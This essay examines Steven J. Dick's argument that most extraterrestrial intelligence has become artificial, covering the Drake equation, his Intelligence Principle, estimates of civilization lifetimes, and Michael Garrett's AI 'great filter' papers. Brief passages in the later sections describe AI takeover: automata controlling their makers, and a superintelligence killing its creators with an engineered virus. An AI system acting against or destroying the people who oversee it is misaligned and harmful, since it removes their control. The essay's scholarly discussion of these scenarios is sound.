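# Steven J. Dick's "The Postbiological Universe": the 2006 lecture and the 2008 Acta Astronautica paper

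## What did Dick present in 2006 and publish in 2008?

"The Postbiological Universe" is a 2006 lecture and a six-page 2008 journal paper by the American astronomer and historian of science Steven J. Dick. Dick argues that if intelligence exists beyond Earth, which he does not try to show, most of it has probably changed from biological to artificial, because civilizations older than ours have had a very long time to build better minds than the ones evolution gave them.

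Dick gave the lecture at the 57th International Astronautical Congress, held in Valencia, Spain, from 2 to 6 October 2006. It was part of the congress's symposium on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and was the first in the Billingham Cutting-Edge Lecture series, which honors John Billingham, who had led NASA's SETI work. The congress catalogued it as paper IAC-06-A4.2.01. "The Postbiological Universe" was then published in *Acta Astronautica*, volume 62, April–May 2008, pages 499 to 504, according to *Publications by theme*, Dick's own list of his writings.

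Dick was NASA's chief historian from 2003 to 2009. According to the announcement of the talk, the International Academy of Astronautics' *2006 Billingham Cutting-Edge Lecture* (2006), he had studied astrophysics at Indiana University, taken a doctorate there in the history and philosophy of science, and then spent 24 years as an astronomer and historian at the US Naval Observatory in Washington. Two of his books trace the debate about life on other worlds: *Plurality of Worlds* (1982) runs from Democritus to Kant, and *The Biological Universe* (1996) covers the twentieth century. He had also worked in the field he was criticizing, as official SETI historian until Congress canceled NASA's program in 1993. Dick (2008) recalls this in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, a one-page *New Scientist* article in which he calls himself a fan of the search.

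### SETI and the Drake equation

In most SETI work, astronomers point radio telescopes at stars and look for a transmission that no natural source would produce. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued for such searches in *Nature* in 1959, and the next year the astronomer Frank Drake ran the first modern radio search. Nobody had picked up a message by the time Dick wrote for *New Scientist*. He did not think this counted against the search, since astronomers had covered only a tiny part of the Galaxy over a limited range of frequencies. He worried more that "we may have been looking for the wrong thing."

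The wrong thing Dick had in mind was a creature much like us with a longer history. SETI scientists readily grant that any civilization they find would probably be far older than ours, but they search as if it had stayed at roughly our level of development. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003), the fullest version of his argument, offers a practical reason for this. They have to search with the technology they have, so they prefer to suppose that the aliens have similar technology. Dick accepts that as one possibility among many, and possibly not the likeliest.

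Most discussions of the subject, Dick's included, start from an equation that Drake devised. It estimates N, the number of detectable technological civilizations in the Galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Dick's group |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Rate at which stars suitable for the development of intelligent life form | Astronomical |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | Astronomical |
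| ne | Number of planets in each such system with an environment suitable for life | Astronomical |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Biological |
| fi | Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence emerges | Biological |
| fc | Fraction of planets with intelligent life that develop a technological civilization | Cultural |
| L | Lifetime of a technological civilization | Cultural |

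The first six factors multiplied together give the number of new civilizations per year. Multiplying that rate by L, the number of years a civilization lasts, gives N, the number that exist at a given time. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that ten suitable stars form each year, half have planets, each of those systems has two habitable planets, life starts on half of these, intelligence evolves on a fifth of the planets with life, and every intelligent species builds technology. Then 10 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1, so one new civilization appears per year and N is numerically equal to L. If civilizations last 10,000 years, about 10,000 of them exist at any moment. This is why people who argue about N so often end up arguing about L, which Dick concedes we know almost nothing about.

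Dick's case begins with the right-hand column of the table. In the abstract of his lecture *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) describes the three groups as components of cosmic evolution, the history that runs from stars and planets through living things to societies. Cultural evolution, the last component, is change in knowledge, technology and institutions, which people pass on by learning rather than through their genes. Dick holds that it works so much faster than the other two that it dominates them completely, and that SETI scientists nevertheless leave it out. He partly excuses them, because nobody understands cultural evolution well even on Earth and nobody can predict where it leads. He is a little inconsistent about which factors are cultural. The 2003 diagram of the equation has both fc and L under the cultural heading, while in the text he treats L as the only factor that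 poses a problem of cultural evolution. Nearly all of his argument concerns L.

The equation also gives only the number of civilizations, while Dick's later claims are about what kind they are. N would be the same for a galaxy with a thousand societies of communicating animals and one with a thousand societies of machines. In the 2006 abstract, Dick describes N more narrowly, as the number of civilizations that communicate by radio. On that reading, machines with no use for radio would not be counted.

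### From a biological to a postbiological universe

Dick had already distinguished two kinds of universe in *Astrobiology and the Biological Universe* (Dick 2002), a talk to the American Astronomical Society in January 2003. In a physical universe, cosmic evolution commonly stops at planets, stars and galaxies, while in a biological universe it routinely goes on to produce life, mind and intelligence. He illustrated the mostly physical universe with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series and the biological one with the works of Arthur C. Clarke. He thought astronomers faced a choice between the two as large as the one they had faced four centuries earlier between an Earth-centered and a Sun-centered system. He added only in the last line of the abstract that, on a long enough view, we might live in a postbiological universe instead.

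Adding a postbiological universe to the physical and biological ones narrowed the meaning of "biological." Previously, a biological universe was one with plenty of life and mind in it, whatever the minds were made of. To contrast with "postbiological," the word had to mean flesh and blood. Dick uses it that way in 2006, when he ties the biological universe to the usual SETI assumption of flesh-and-blood intelligence considerably older than our civilization.

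Dick defines the postbiological universe most carefully in his 2003 paper, as one in which "the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood intelligence." Its successor is artificial intelligence, a product of culture rather than natural selection. Dick explains that the term doesn't exclude biological intelligence, since we exist, or simpler life, since microbes may be everywhere. He adds the qualification "in proportion to its longevity, L," which is not very clear but presumably means that the longer civilizations last, the larger the artificial majority becomes.

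Dick's standard of a majority is demanding. Finding one machine civilization in the Galaxy would be a major discovery, but it would not make the universe postbiological in his sense. For that, the change from biology to machinery must be normal among civilizations that survive.

### Who had said it before

Dick credits three earlier books with raising the idea. The oldest, *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) by R. MacGowan and F. I. Ordway, is also the bleakest, at least in the passage Dick quotes. MacGowan and Ordway thought that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their complete control. Its only defense would be to keep the machines clearly less intelligent than their makers, and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals.

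Hardly anyone took this up, which Dick attributes to bad timing. In the same year, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. Its last chapter discussed artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations, but only in very general terms, and the rest of the book assumed biological beings. Those other chapters were exciting, and in 1966, when the study of artificial intelligence was still rudimentary, they also seemed more realistic and easier to check. For about forty years afterward, SETI researchers focused almost exclusively on biological beings.

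The other two books Dick names are *Are We Alone?* (1995), by the physicist Paul Davies, and *Sharing the Universe* (1998), by the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak. Dick says they "broached" the subject. He cites five pages of Davies and mainly seven of Shostak, which fits that description. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used the word "postbiological" in *Mind Children* (1988) for the future he expected on Earth, where machines would displace the human race within a few generations. Dick extends Moravec's forecast by asking what it would imply if the same thing had been happening elsewhere for billions of years.

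In the 2006 abstract, Dick says that none of his forerunners had given the idea the attention it deserved as a consequence of cultural evolution, or carried it to its logical conclusion with a careful analysis of what it means for SETI. He bases his own argument on a premise he calls the Intelligence Principle, roughly that a culture will improve intelligence wherever it can.

The second complaint is a little unfair to Shostak. Tough (2002), in *Post-biological Implications for SETI*, quotes him suggesting that intelligent machines might gather around dense interstellar gas clouds, and that astronomers should therefore aim their telescopes at some unconventional targets, since "we are looking for intelligence, after all, not biology." Shostak did therefore identify a consequence for the search, though briefly. The complaint was also somewhat out of date by 2006, because Dick himself had published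 on both points in 2003. The abstract's short reference list includes his 1996 book but omits the 2003 paper.

### The versions of the argument

Dick had been presenting the argument for four years before Valencia. On 26 April 2002 he gave the keynote, "SETI and the Post-Biological Universe," at a weekend meeting of the SETI League, a membership society that supports the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, at the College of New Jersey in Trenton. The SETI League's *Photo Gallery* puts the gathering at 34 members. In the contents list of the League's *Proceedings of SETICon02* (2002), a reply by Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, directly follows the talk. Tough welcomed a "bold new post-biological hypothesis" and judged it quite likely, or at least quite possible, that we live in a postbiological galaxy.

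Dick published the long version in 2003 as "Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe, and SETI," a ten-page paper in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* (volume 2, pages 65–74). The journal was new, and Dick was one of its associate editors, according to the SETI League's *SETI and the Post-Biological Universe* (2002). He gave the Valencia lecture in 2006 and published the *Acta Astronautica* paper in 2008. The 2008 paper is a little over half as long as the 2003 paper.

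Dick then took the thesis to a wider public in the *New Scientist* article, which appeared on 31 May 2008, within weeks of the journal paper. His publication list also includes a *Popular Science* piece from that year, "Could Robot Aliens Exist?" In 2009 he published a three-page article in the journal *Futures*, "The Postbiological Universe and our Future in Space."

In 2009 NASA published *Cosmos and Culture*, a large volume that Dick edited with Mark Lupisella. Its fourteenth chapter, Dick's "Bringing Culture to Cosmos: The Postbiological Universe," is a republication of his 2003 paper (see the footnote on the chapter's first page), although its title and date suggest a successor to the 2008 paper. NASA's catalogue entry for Dick (2009), *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, gives only the 2009 date, so readers who find the chapter there can easily mistake the oldest full statement of the argument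 for the newest. The chapter is also free to download, whereas the International Astronautical Federation restricts access to the manuscript of the 2006 lecture.

The full text of the 2008 paper was not available, so this account is based on the 2006 abstract, the *New Scientist* article, the complete 2003 text, and a Universe Today news report that summarized the 2008 paper and quoted a passage from it. Steps in the reasoning that come only from the 2003 text are marked with that date.

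## How does the restated argument work, and what did it change?

Dick's argument of 2006 and 2008 is short enough to set out in five steps.

1. Civilizations thousands, millions or billions of years older than ours have undergone cultural evolution. Dick calls this the one certainty about them.
2. Cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, so over such long periods it does more to change what a civilization's members are like.
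3. The Intelligence Principle gives cultural evolution a direction, toward greater intelligence.
4. Artificial intelligence is the most open route to greater intelligence, meaning the one with the fewest built-in limits.
5. Old civilizations have therefore probably taken that route, and we live in a postbiological universe.

The claims that old civilizations have changed and that culture changes faster than genes are hard to dispute. *Imagining the Alien* (2026), an essay on how human habits of thought color our ideas of extraterrestrials, says AI is now advancing about a million times as fast as biological evolution, and infers, much as Dick did, that what happened on Earth may have happened elsewhere. But these claims don't establish what civilizations will change into. A civilization could spend a million years changing its music, religion and forms of government and still be biological.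 Dick needs the Intelligence Principle to argue that civilizations would improve their intelligence, and the claim about routes to argue that this improvement would lead to machines.

In 2006, Dick barely argues for the step from improving intelligence to AI. He writes only that extraterrestrials will have looked for the best way to improve their intelligence and may have arrived at AI. He gives his reasons in the 2003 paper, where he treats most other technologies as aids to AI: biotechnology is a step toward it, nanotechnology will help build it, and space travel will spread it. Genetic engineering is the only separate way to increase intelligence that he considers, and he thinks the structure of the human brain limits how far it can go.

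That is weak support for a claim about aliens, whose brains need not have our limits. In the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, a set of papers from a 2015 symposium, the chemist Steven Benner describes how a civilization could leave natural selection behind and remain biological. Humans are close to being able to edit the genes they pass on, and Benner argues that any species able to cross interstellar space would almost certainly have done this already, if only because DNA like ours could not tolerate the radiation on the way. But he is writing about fitness, not intelligence, so he gives no reason to think that edited brains could keep up with machines.

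### The Intelligence Principle

Dick's wording of the principle stayed the same from 2003 to 2008, apart from one added "that." He holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence," and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved."

This combines a claim about what drives cultures with a prediction about what they will do. The prediction is the stronger of the two, since a combination of other drives can outweigh even the most powerful one. In the summary of the 2003 paper, Dick calls the improvement of intelligence "a central driving force," while the 2006 and 2008 versions both have "the." He may not have meant anything by "a," but if there are several central forces, some of them could push against smarter minds, and it no longer follows that intelligence will be improved.

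Dick's 2003 defense of the principle is Darwinian. He argues that individuals, groups and societies try to increase their knowledge because it gives them an advantage over others. Intelligence gave our species a similar advantage, since its larger and better brains allowed it to outcompete other hominids and dominate the planet. Those with more knowledge and intelligence therefore tend to survive and spread. Dick expects this to hold for cultures too, so that a society that can raise its intelligence will do so, or refuse "at its own peril."

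The human record supports only part of this. By intelligence Dick mainly means the capacity of a species, which depends on the size and structure of its brain, and he notes that ours has not changed in 100,000 years. Yet he dates the flowering of human culture to between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, and farming, writing and computers came later still. People accumulated this knowledge without becoming more intelligent in his sense. In *The Earthling’s Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that our ability to sustain cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned, is central to our success as a species. He concludes that we have less to fear from superintelligent machines than many people think. Dick could answer that until recently nobody could improve the brain, and that his principle applies only where improvement is possible. That is fair, but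 it means his prediction has no completed example to support it.

Dick also places the principle among existing theories of how cultures change, which social scientists have modeled in two broad ways. In Spencerian models, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies pass through definite stages from simple to complex and from lower to higher. In Darwinian models, ideas and practices vary, people pass them on, and some spread at the expense of others, with no particular direction. Most social scientists have rejected Spencer's scheme as too simple. Darwinian models have multiplied since the 1970s, among them E. O. Wilson's sociobiology, Richard Dawkins's memes, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's "dual inheritance" theory, which uses the mathematics of population genetics to describe how culture spreads. Dick reports that all these Darwinian models have considerable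 problems and that Boyd and Richerson acknowledge their equations cannot yet make quantitative predictions.

Dick calls the Intelligence Principle a hybrid because it keeps the gradual change of the Darwinian models, with no fixed stages, but adds a direction, as Spencer's models do. That direction is toward greater intelligence, and Dick infers it from the fact that minds govern culture and have goals. But minds have many goals, and direction is the part of Spencer that most needs defending, since the Darwinian models do without it.

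### What changed after 2003

The later versions keep the conclusion and drop much of the support.

| Part of the argument | 2003 paper | 2006 abstract and *New Scientist* article |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The need to think about biology and culture over astronomical spans of time | The neglect of culture as a component of cosmic evolution |
| Ages and lifetimes | Dick estimates both at length | Dick says only that other civilizations would be older |
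| Theories of cultural evolution | Dick surveys them over several pages | Dick gives them a sentence or two |
| Intelligence Principle | Dick states and defends it | Dick states it without the defense |
| Strong AI | Dick accepts it and notes the dispute | Dick omits it in 2006 and lists it as an assumption in 2008 |
| Objections | Dick deals with them as they come up | Dick collects them in a list in 2008 |

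In 2003 Dick called his reasoning "Stapledonian thinking," after Olaf Stapledon, whose novels follow minds and societies across the history of the cosmos. He also presented the postbiological universe as one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a galaxy old enough to be full of spacefaring civilizations shows no sign of them. Neither the name nor the paradox appears in the two short later texts, though the journal paper probably contained more than they do. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?* repeats the 2003 estimate of how old other civilizations could be, and adds that chimpanzees also develop tools and pass them down. This example is new since 2003, though the reporter may have added it. It suggests that culture can arise in more than one species, which supports the start of the argument but not the Intelligence Principle.

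Dick's request to other fields is the most interesting addition. In 2003 he had looked for a theory in the social sciences without finding one, and had urged researchers to place AI in a cosmic context. In 2006 he asked SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts such as Moravec to judge the strengths and weaknesses of his idea. The *New Scientist* article is closer to recruitment, presenting the subject to AI researchers as an opportunity.

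Encyclopedia's *Postbiological Evolution* (2022), a copy of a HandWiki article, attributes to Dick a version of the argument with five assumptions: that natural selection produces intelligence beyond Earth, that this intelligence is older than ours, that intelligence results in culture, that culture evolves, and that increasing intelligence is a central goal of cultural evolution. The article cites no source for the list, which is not in the 2003 paper, the 2006 abstract or the *New Scientist* piece. It may come from the 2008 journal paper or from somebody's summary. The article also dates the Intelligence Principle to 1996, although Dick introduces the name in 2003 without referring to anything earlier. It is safer not to quote the list as Dick's until someone finds it in a text he wrote. The list also omits the assumption that artificial intelligence is possible, so a reader could accept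 all five points and still believe that old civilizations are biological.

### Dick's own objections

In *New Scientist*, Dick names four assumptions that a critic could reject, then adds what he thinks may be the main weakness. He doesn't answer any of them there, so the replies have to come from the 2003 paper or from what he could reasonably have said.

The assumption that intelligence drives cultural evolution is the most open to attack. A society might care more about stability, or decide that it does not want successors. Dick had addressed a version of this objection in 2003, when he granted that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made a similar forecast, might underestimate the moral resistance. He remarked that the American dispute over abortion is a small matter next to the replacement of a species. He also cited the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments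 to regulate biotechnology in order to preserve human nature. Dick replied that such objections may lose their force in the long run "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself." This reply is circular because it relies on the principle to show that moral resistance won't keep a society from building better minds, which is the point in dispute.

Competition gives Dick a better reply. Restraint fails if any society, in any generation, builds the machines even once. This is a serious point on a planet of rival states, and it is presumably what Dick meant by "peril." It is much weaker on a planet with a single government, or one where rivals can check on each other. Part of the peril he describes is competition from AI itself, which threatens nobody until someone builds it. Dick also quotes MacGowan and Ordway's suggestion of keeping machines less intelligent than their makers, but he doesn't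 explain why it would fail. A frightened society might enforce such a rule. Dick's claim allows for some exceptions because it covers only a majority of societies, but nobody knows how many exceptions there would be.

Dick also has no theory of cultural evolution to support the Intelligence Principle. In 2003 he concedes that nobody has a good one yet, and that even a good one would not let us predict our own future, much less anyone else's. He describes himself as reduced to extrapolating current trends with the help of very general evolutionary ideas. The principle is therefore a working assumption drawn from one species, and "central driving force" is too strong a name for it. *Imagining the Alien* adds that the goals of advanced extraterrestrials may be beyond our understanding, in which case we can't be confident that they include greater intelligence.

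Later writers have mostly used the principle rather than tested it. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic and Robert Bradbury adopt it as a premise in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) more or less do the same in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, a report, co-authored by Dick, on an MIT meeting about giant machine intelligences. Curtis and colleagues cite a forthcoming chapter in which Dick adds algorithms to gene-culture coevolution, the theory that genes and culture shape each other. This gives machines a place in the theory but does not establish which way the combined process runs. They also note that researchers still disagree about what "post-biological" means.

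Cirkovic is friendly to the principle, but one of his arguments raises a problem for it. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he proposes that once a civilization becomes postbiological, the principle could replace the genetic rules sociobiologists use to explain behavior. He also argues that becoming postbiological would remove most, if not all, biological motives. He writes that life expands into every available niche because natural selection favors expansion, so a civilization no longer subject to natural selection need not expand at all. The same reasoning applies to the drive to increase intelligence. Dick argued for that drive in 2003 on the grounds that intelligence has selective advantage, so if selection stops, he needs another reason for machines to keep improving themselves.

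Dick next assumes strong AI, by which he means that it is possible to build machines functionally equal or superior to human intelligence. In 2003 he cites the philosopher John Searle as an opponent, though he does not name him in *New Scientist*. In 1980 Searle argued against a different claim, that a programmed computer literally has a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to match incoming Chinese characters with suitable replies. People outside would wrongly believe that someone in the room understood Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dick needs only machines that perform as well as minds do, and the room meets that standard. Searle's argument would matter if Dick were asking whether a postbiological universe contained any experience.

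Dick answered in 2003 that strong AI would "prove increasingly true" the more time there was to work on it, and that extraterrestrials have had plenty. This is a good answer if strong AI is merely hard to build, but more time would not help if it were impossible.

Long-term progress is easier to defend. Dick points out that although individual civilizations on Earth have often fallen, civilization as a whole has survived for five thousand years, and even the most conservative technological societies have changed. His argument needs progress to continue only until a civilization builds its successors, which he estimates takes a few centuries or millennia. If progress stopped after that, the machine civilization would stagnate, but the universe would still be postbiological. The main threat to his argument is a civilization that repeatedly collapses shortly before it builds its successors.

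The fourth item on the list conflicts with Dick's earlier position. In 2008 he says that his scenario assumes postbiologicals are not themselves subject to cultural evolution. In 2003 he said that they are, because nothing in the universe remains static, and speculated that they might end up with powers like those we ascribe to gods. He may have changed his mind, or he may have shortened the point too much to fit it on a magazine page. The 2003 position is the better one. Curtis and colleagues provide a physical reason for it when they discuss swarms of computers that draw power from the surroundings of giant black holes. In one of their examples, a signal takes about 3.3 years to travel from the center of the swarm to its edge. A machine of that size would have trouble thinking as one mind. It might become something like an ecosystem of smaller minds, some cooperating and some competing,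 and the competition would be a new source of evolution.

Cirkovic (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, argues that in a broad range of scenarios the trend away from nature eventually reverses, and postbiological civilizations merge back into a living universe, understood much more broadly than we understand it now. He compares this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. In the end, nobody could tell the products of culture from the natural environment. Cirkovic admits that anyone writing on the subject can offer only "a few radical speculations," and there is no evidence for this one. Dick holds that most civilizations have left the biological stage because it is short compared with the time available. By the same reasoning, if the machine stage is also short, most civilizations have left that too, and artificial intelligence is not the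 majority, contrary to Dick's conclusion.

This is close to what Dick suspects is the chief weakness of his idea, that it "is not bold enough" and depends too much on how the world looks at the dawn of the computer age. He had partly answered this in 2003, when he wrote that AI would still be a predominant factor in the year 3001 unless human thought changed as greatly as it had with the origin of Western science. But he also observed that nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, because the basic concepts did not exist. His forecast covers one millennium, while his argument is about civilizations that may have had millions of millennia. Over that length of time, it is much easier to believe that old minds are unlike ours than that "artificial intelligence" is the right name for them.

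## How long does the change take, and is artificial intelligence the likeliest kind?

Dick's claim that old civilizations have become artificial depends on old civilizations existing. His 2003 paper addresses this using A, the maximum age an extraterrestrial civilization could have reached by now, and L, the lifetime in the Drake equation. Astronomy gives a fairly secure value for A, but more of the argument depends on L, which is mostly guesswork.

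### The oldest possible minds

Dick finds A by subtraction. He starts with the age of the universe, which NASA's Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe had just measured as 13.7 billion years, give or take one percent. The first stars formed about 200 million years after the Big Bang, but they had 300 to 1,000 times the mass of the Sun and soon burned out. Dick allows about a billion years for stars like the Sun to appear, so the oldest of them are roughly 12.5 billion years old. By the time they formed, earlier stars had produced enough heavy elements for rocky planets. Intelligence took about five billion years to evolve on Earth, so if it took as long elsewhere, the first minds could have emerged 7.5 billion years ago. Universe Today gives the same figures in its report on the 2008 paper, so Dick had apparently not revised them.

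Dick says intelligence could have evolved in our Galaxy four to five billion years ago, because its oldest stars are 10 to 11 billion years old. Subtracting the same five billion years from those ages gives five to six billion. He may have allowed another billion years for heavy elements to build up, but he doesn't explain the difference, and it doesn't affect his argument.

The five billion years for intelligence to evolve is the least certain estimate, since it comes from one planet. But even if intelligence usually needed ten billion years, A would still be large, because the oldest civilizations would be 2.5 billion years old.

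Dick compares his result with those of three other astronomers. Ray Norris calculated a median age of 1.7 billion years for civilizations, assuming that those born five billion years ago are now dying along with their stars. Dick thinks this may be too pessimistic, because a civilization that old could have moved. Mario Livio used the peak in stars' carbon production to argue that the first civilizations would appear when the universe was about ten billion years old, or 3.7 billion years ago. Nikolai Kardashev got an age of six to eight billion years from cosmological models.

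From these estimates Dick concludes that A lies between 1.7 and 8 billion years. The lower figure, Norris's, doesn't belong in that range because it is a median, the age that half of all civilizations exceed, while A is a maximum. Without it, the range begins at Livio's 3.7 billion. A median is in some ways more useful to Dick, whose claim is about most civilizations rather than the oldest one. But Norris gets such a high median by assuming that civilizations survive until their stars die, and how long they survive is the unknown that L is supposed to represent.

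### How long civilizations last

Our only evidence about L is our own case. We have had radio for about a century, so L is at least 100 years. Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and others generally assumed about a million, and even some pessimists allowed 10,000. Dick observes that estimates depend heavily on temperament. Iosif Shklovskii, a SETI pioneer, became a pessimist late in life, partly because of political events in the Soviet Union.

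Dick uses catastrophes to estimate an upper limit on L. He doubts that a nuclear war would destroy civilization everywhere, since some part of it would probably survive well enough to rebuild. Natural disasters worry him more. According to the studies he cites, an impact large enough to bring down civilization might happen every 300,000 years, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen every few tens of millions of years. If no civilization can overcome such events, he puts L between 100 years and tens of millions of years, though the upper figure assumes recovery from the smaller impacts. If civilizations can prevent the disasters, or settle part of their population in space, L could approach A. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 70 percent chance of lasting five more centuries, and thought that if it did, it could last millions of years.

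The range for L, from a century to billions of years, is too wide to be much of an estimate. But Dick mainly needs to know whether L passes a threshold, which he sets surprisingly low.

| L (years) | Dick's stage of cultural evolution |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological |

Dick counts from when a civilization enters the age of electronic computers, which on Earth came at almost the same time as radio communication. A civilization that lasts less than a few hundred years may not have time to design, build and launch intelligent machines. He expects cyborgs and genetically engineered people between 100 and 1,000 years, and thinks a civilization like ours will "almost certainly" have made the change after 1,000 years. He extrapolates these boundaries from forecasts for Earth by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the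 physicist Frank Tipler, not from a theory of cultural evolution, and he allows far more time than the forecasters did.

The table is a little confusing because it uses L, a lifetime, where it seems to need an age. A civilization that will last a million years is still biological in its fiftieth year. The table also has no place for a civilization that stops at the hybrid stage, or for a species like the one Steven Benner describes, which edits its own genes and stays biological.

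### One in a million

Dick uses the thousand-year threshold to estimate the share of civilizations that are biological. He reasons that technological civilizations remain biological for a few thousand years at most, while intelligence has had billions of years to develop. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so "only one in a million civilizations are biological."

This holds if every civilization makes the change and the resulting machines last a billion years. Dick doesn't work out what happens otherwise, but the calculation is short. Suppose new civilizations arise at a constant rate. Each is biological for T years on average. A share s of them then become artificial, and these last another P years. At any given time, the number of biological civilizations is the birth rate times T, and the number of artificial ones is the birth rate times s times P. The birth rate cancels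 out, and artificial civilizations are in the majority when

sP > T

With Dick's T of 1,000 years, the two kinds are equally common at these values:

| Postbiological lifetime P | Share s that must make the change |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | One in a million |
| 1 million years | One in a thousand |
| 10,000 years | One in ten |
| 1,000 years | All of them |

Dick's claim that most civilizations are artificial is therefore much safer than his ratio of artificial to biological ones. If only one civilization in 100 makes the change and its machines last a million years, sP is 10,000, and there are ten artificial civilizations for every biological one. The universe is still postbiological, although biological civilizations make up one in 11 of the total instead of one in a million.

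Civilizations that refuse to build successors are a bigger problem, because Dick's figure of a thousand years treats biology as a phase that soon ends, either in machines or in ruin. If one civilization in 100 banned artificial intelligence and stayed biological for a billion years, while the other 99 became machines and lasted equally long, one in 100 would be biological at any given time. That is 10,000 times the share implied by Dick's figure. Machines would still be the majority unless refusal were as common as change, or the societies that refused lasted much longer than those that didn't. Dick expects competition to make refusal rare, but he has no evidence about how long a society that refused would last.

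Dick's claim is safer than a forecast of any particular machine because the word "artificial" is broad, and he doesn't have to say which kind is more likely. It covers both Moravec's robots and Kurzweil's forecast that people will have their brains scanned and willingly go on living as software.

### How sure was Dick?

Dick's stated confidence varied a good deal. In 2003 he was almost certain that the change would come to a civilization that lasted more than 1,000 years, but he also said that his reasoning about lifetimes lacked the certainty of rigorous deduction. In the 2006 abstract, he said only that extraterrestrials "may have long ago advanced" to artificial intelligence.

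Dick expresses nearly the whole range of confidence on one page of the *New Scientist* article. He begins with the same "may," but in the next paragraph writes that "it seems inevitable that we live in a post-biological universe." By the end he admits that the argument is "not made with deductive rigour" and asks only that people study the possibility seriously. A few months later, in Popular Science's *Could Robot Aliens Exist?* (2008), he put the chances that a robotic race exists at "greater than 50/50."

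Some of this variation comes from answering different questions. The *New Scientist* claim is conditional. Dick says that a postbiological universe deserves study "given the existence of ETs." If there are no extraterrestrials, ours is the only civilization and the universe is not yet postbiological. The odds in *Popular Science* carry no such condition. To think that a robotic race probably exists, Dick must also think that other civilizations probably exist, and nothing in his argument about culture supports that. But a single robotic race is much less than the majority his definition requires. His "inevitable" and his "50/50" therefore can't be compared directly.

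Dick was later more cautious. In a 2012 article on cosmic evolution in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, he presented a postbiological universe as one of three possible outcomes, alongside a physical and a biological one. The closing chapter of his 2018 book *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact*, "Summary and Conclusions," has the subtitle "At Home in the Biological (or Postbiological) Universe," which leaves both possibilities open. A subtitle is weak evidence, but this one is closer to the "may" he used in 2006 than to the "inevitable" he used in 2008.

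### What if AI destroys its makers?

Artificial intelligence might also be the reason that civilizations don't last. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggests that AI may be a "great filter", a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilization. The paper appeared in *Acta Astronautica*, the journal that had published Dick's paper.

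Garrett argues that AI improves faster than a civilization can settle other planets, because AI is mainly a problem of computation, while settlement is limited by energy, materials and biology. A civilization therefore faces the dangers of AI while all its members still live on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone. He estimates that L is then only 100 to 200 years. He uses a combined value of about 0.1 for the first three factors of the Drake equation and another 0.1, which he calls optimistic, for the next three. That gives N ≈ 0.01 L, or one or two communicating civilizations in the Galaxy at a time, which would explain why SETI has found nothing.

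Garrett's L is well under Dick's thousand years, but whether the two papers contradict each other depends on how the civilization dies. In one of Garrett's scenarios, rival powers put AI in charge of weapons before it is superintelligent, causing a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and the machines. This counts against Dick because it lowers s, the share of civilizations that become artificial.

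In another scenario, a superintelligence decides that its makers are a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. However horrible, this is no objection to Dick if the machines carry on afterward, since his definition leaves the makers' fate open. An early takeover would shorten T and so increase the artificial majority. Garrett also doubts that machines would see much long-term advantage in merging with biological bodies. This gives little support to Dick's hybrid stage, but skipping that stage would bring the machines sooner.

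The filter therefore defeats Dick's thesis only if it destroys the machines too, and does so almost every time. Suppose that biological civilizations arise at Garrett's own rate of one per century and last 150 years each. If 999 out of 1,000 perish along with their AI, and the remaining one leaves machines that last a million years, the Galaxy would contain on average 1.5 biological civilizations and ten artificial ones.

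Garrett has an answer to this. He agrees that a postbiological civilization would be especially good at space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. But astronomers have seen no sign of civilizations that span many stars, so he infers that such civilizations are extremely rare or don't exist. He describes calamities that end both the biological and the postbiological civilization. The lack of sightings is some evidence against machines that expand and build on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence against machines that stay small or keep quiet.

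A year later Garrett himself proposed another explanation for the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, which cites Dick's papers, suggests that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived but detectable only briefly. He calls this a "transcendence filter." In his model a civilization's technology grows exponentially, and we can detect it only between a lower level, where its signals are too weak, and an upper level, where it uses methods we don't know how to observe. The length of the detectable period is

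τ = (1/α) ln(Kmax/Kmin)

where α is the growth rate and Kmax and Kmin are the two levels. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between them, which is about 20 doublings. If each doubling takes 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. Doublings of five years reduce it to about 100 years, and doublings of one year, which he thinks possible for self-improving machines, to about 20.

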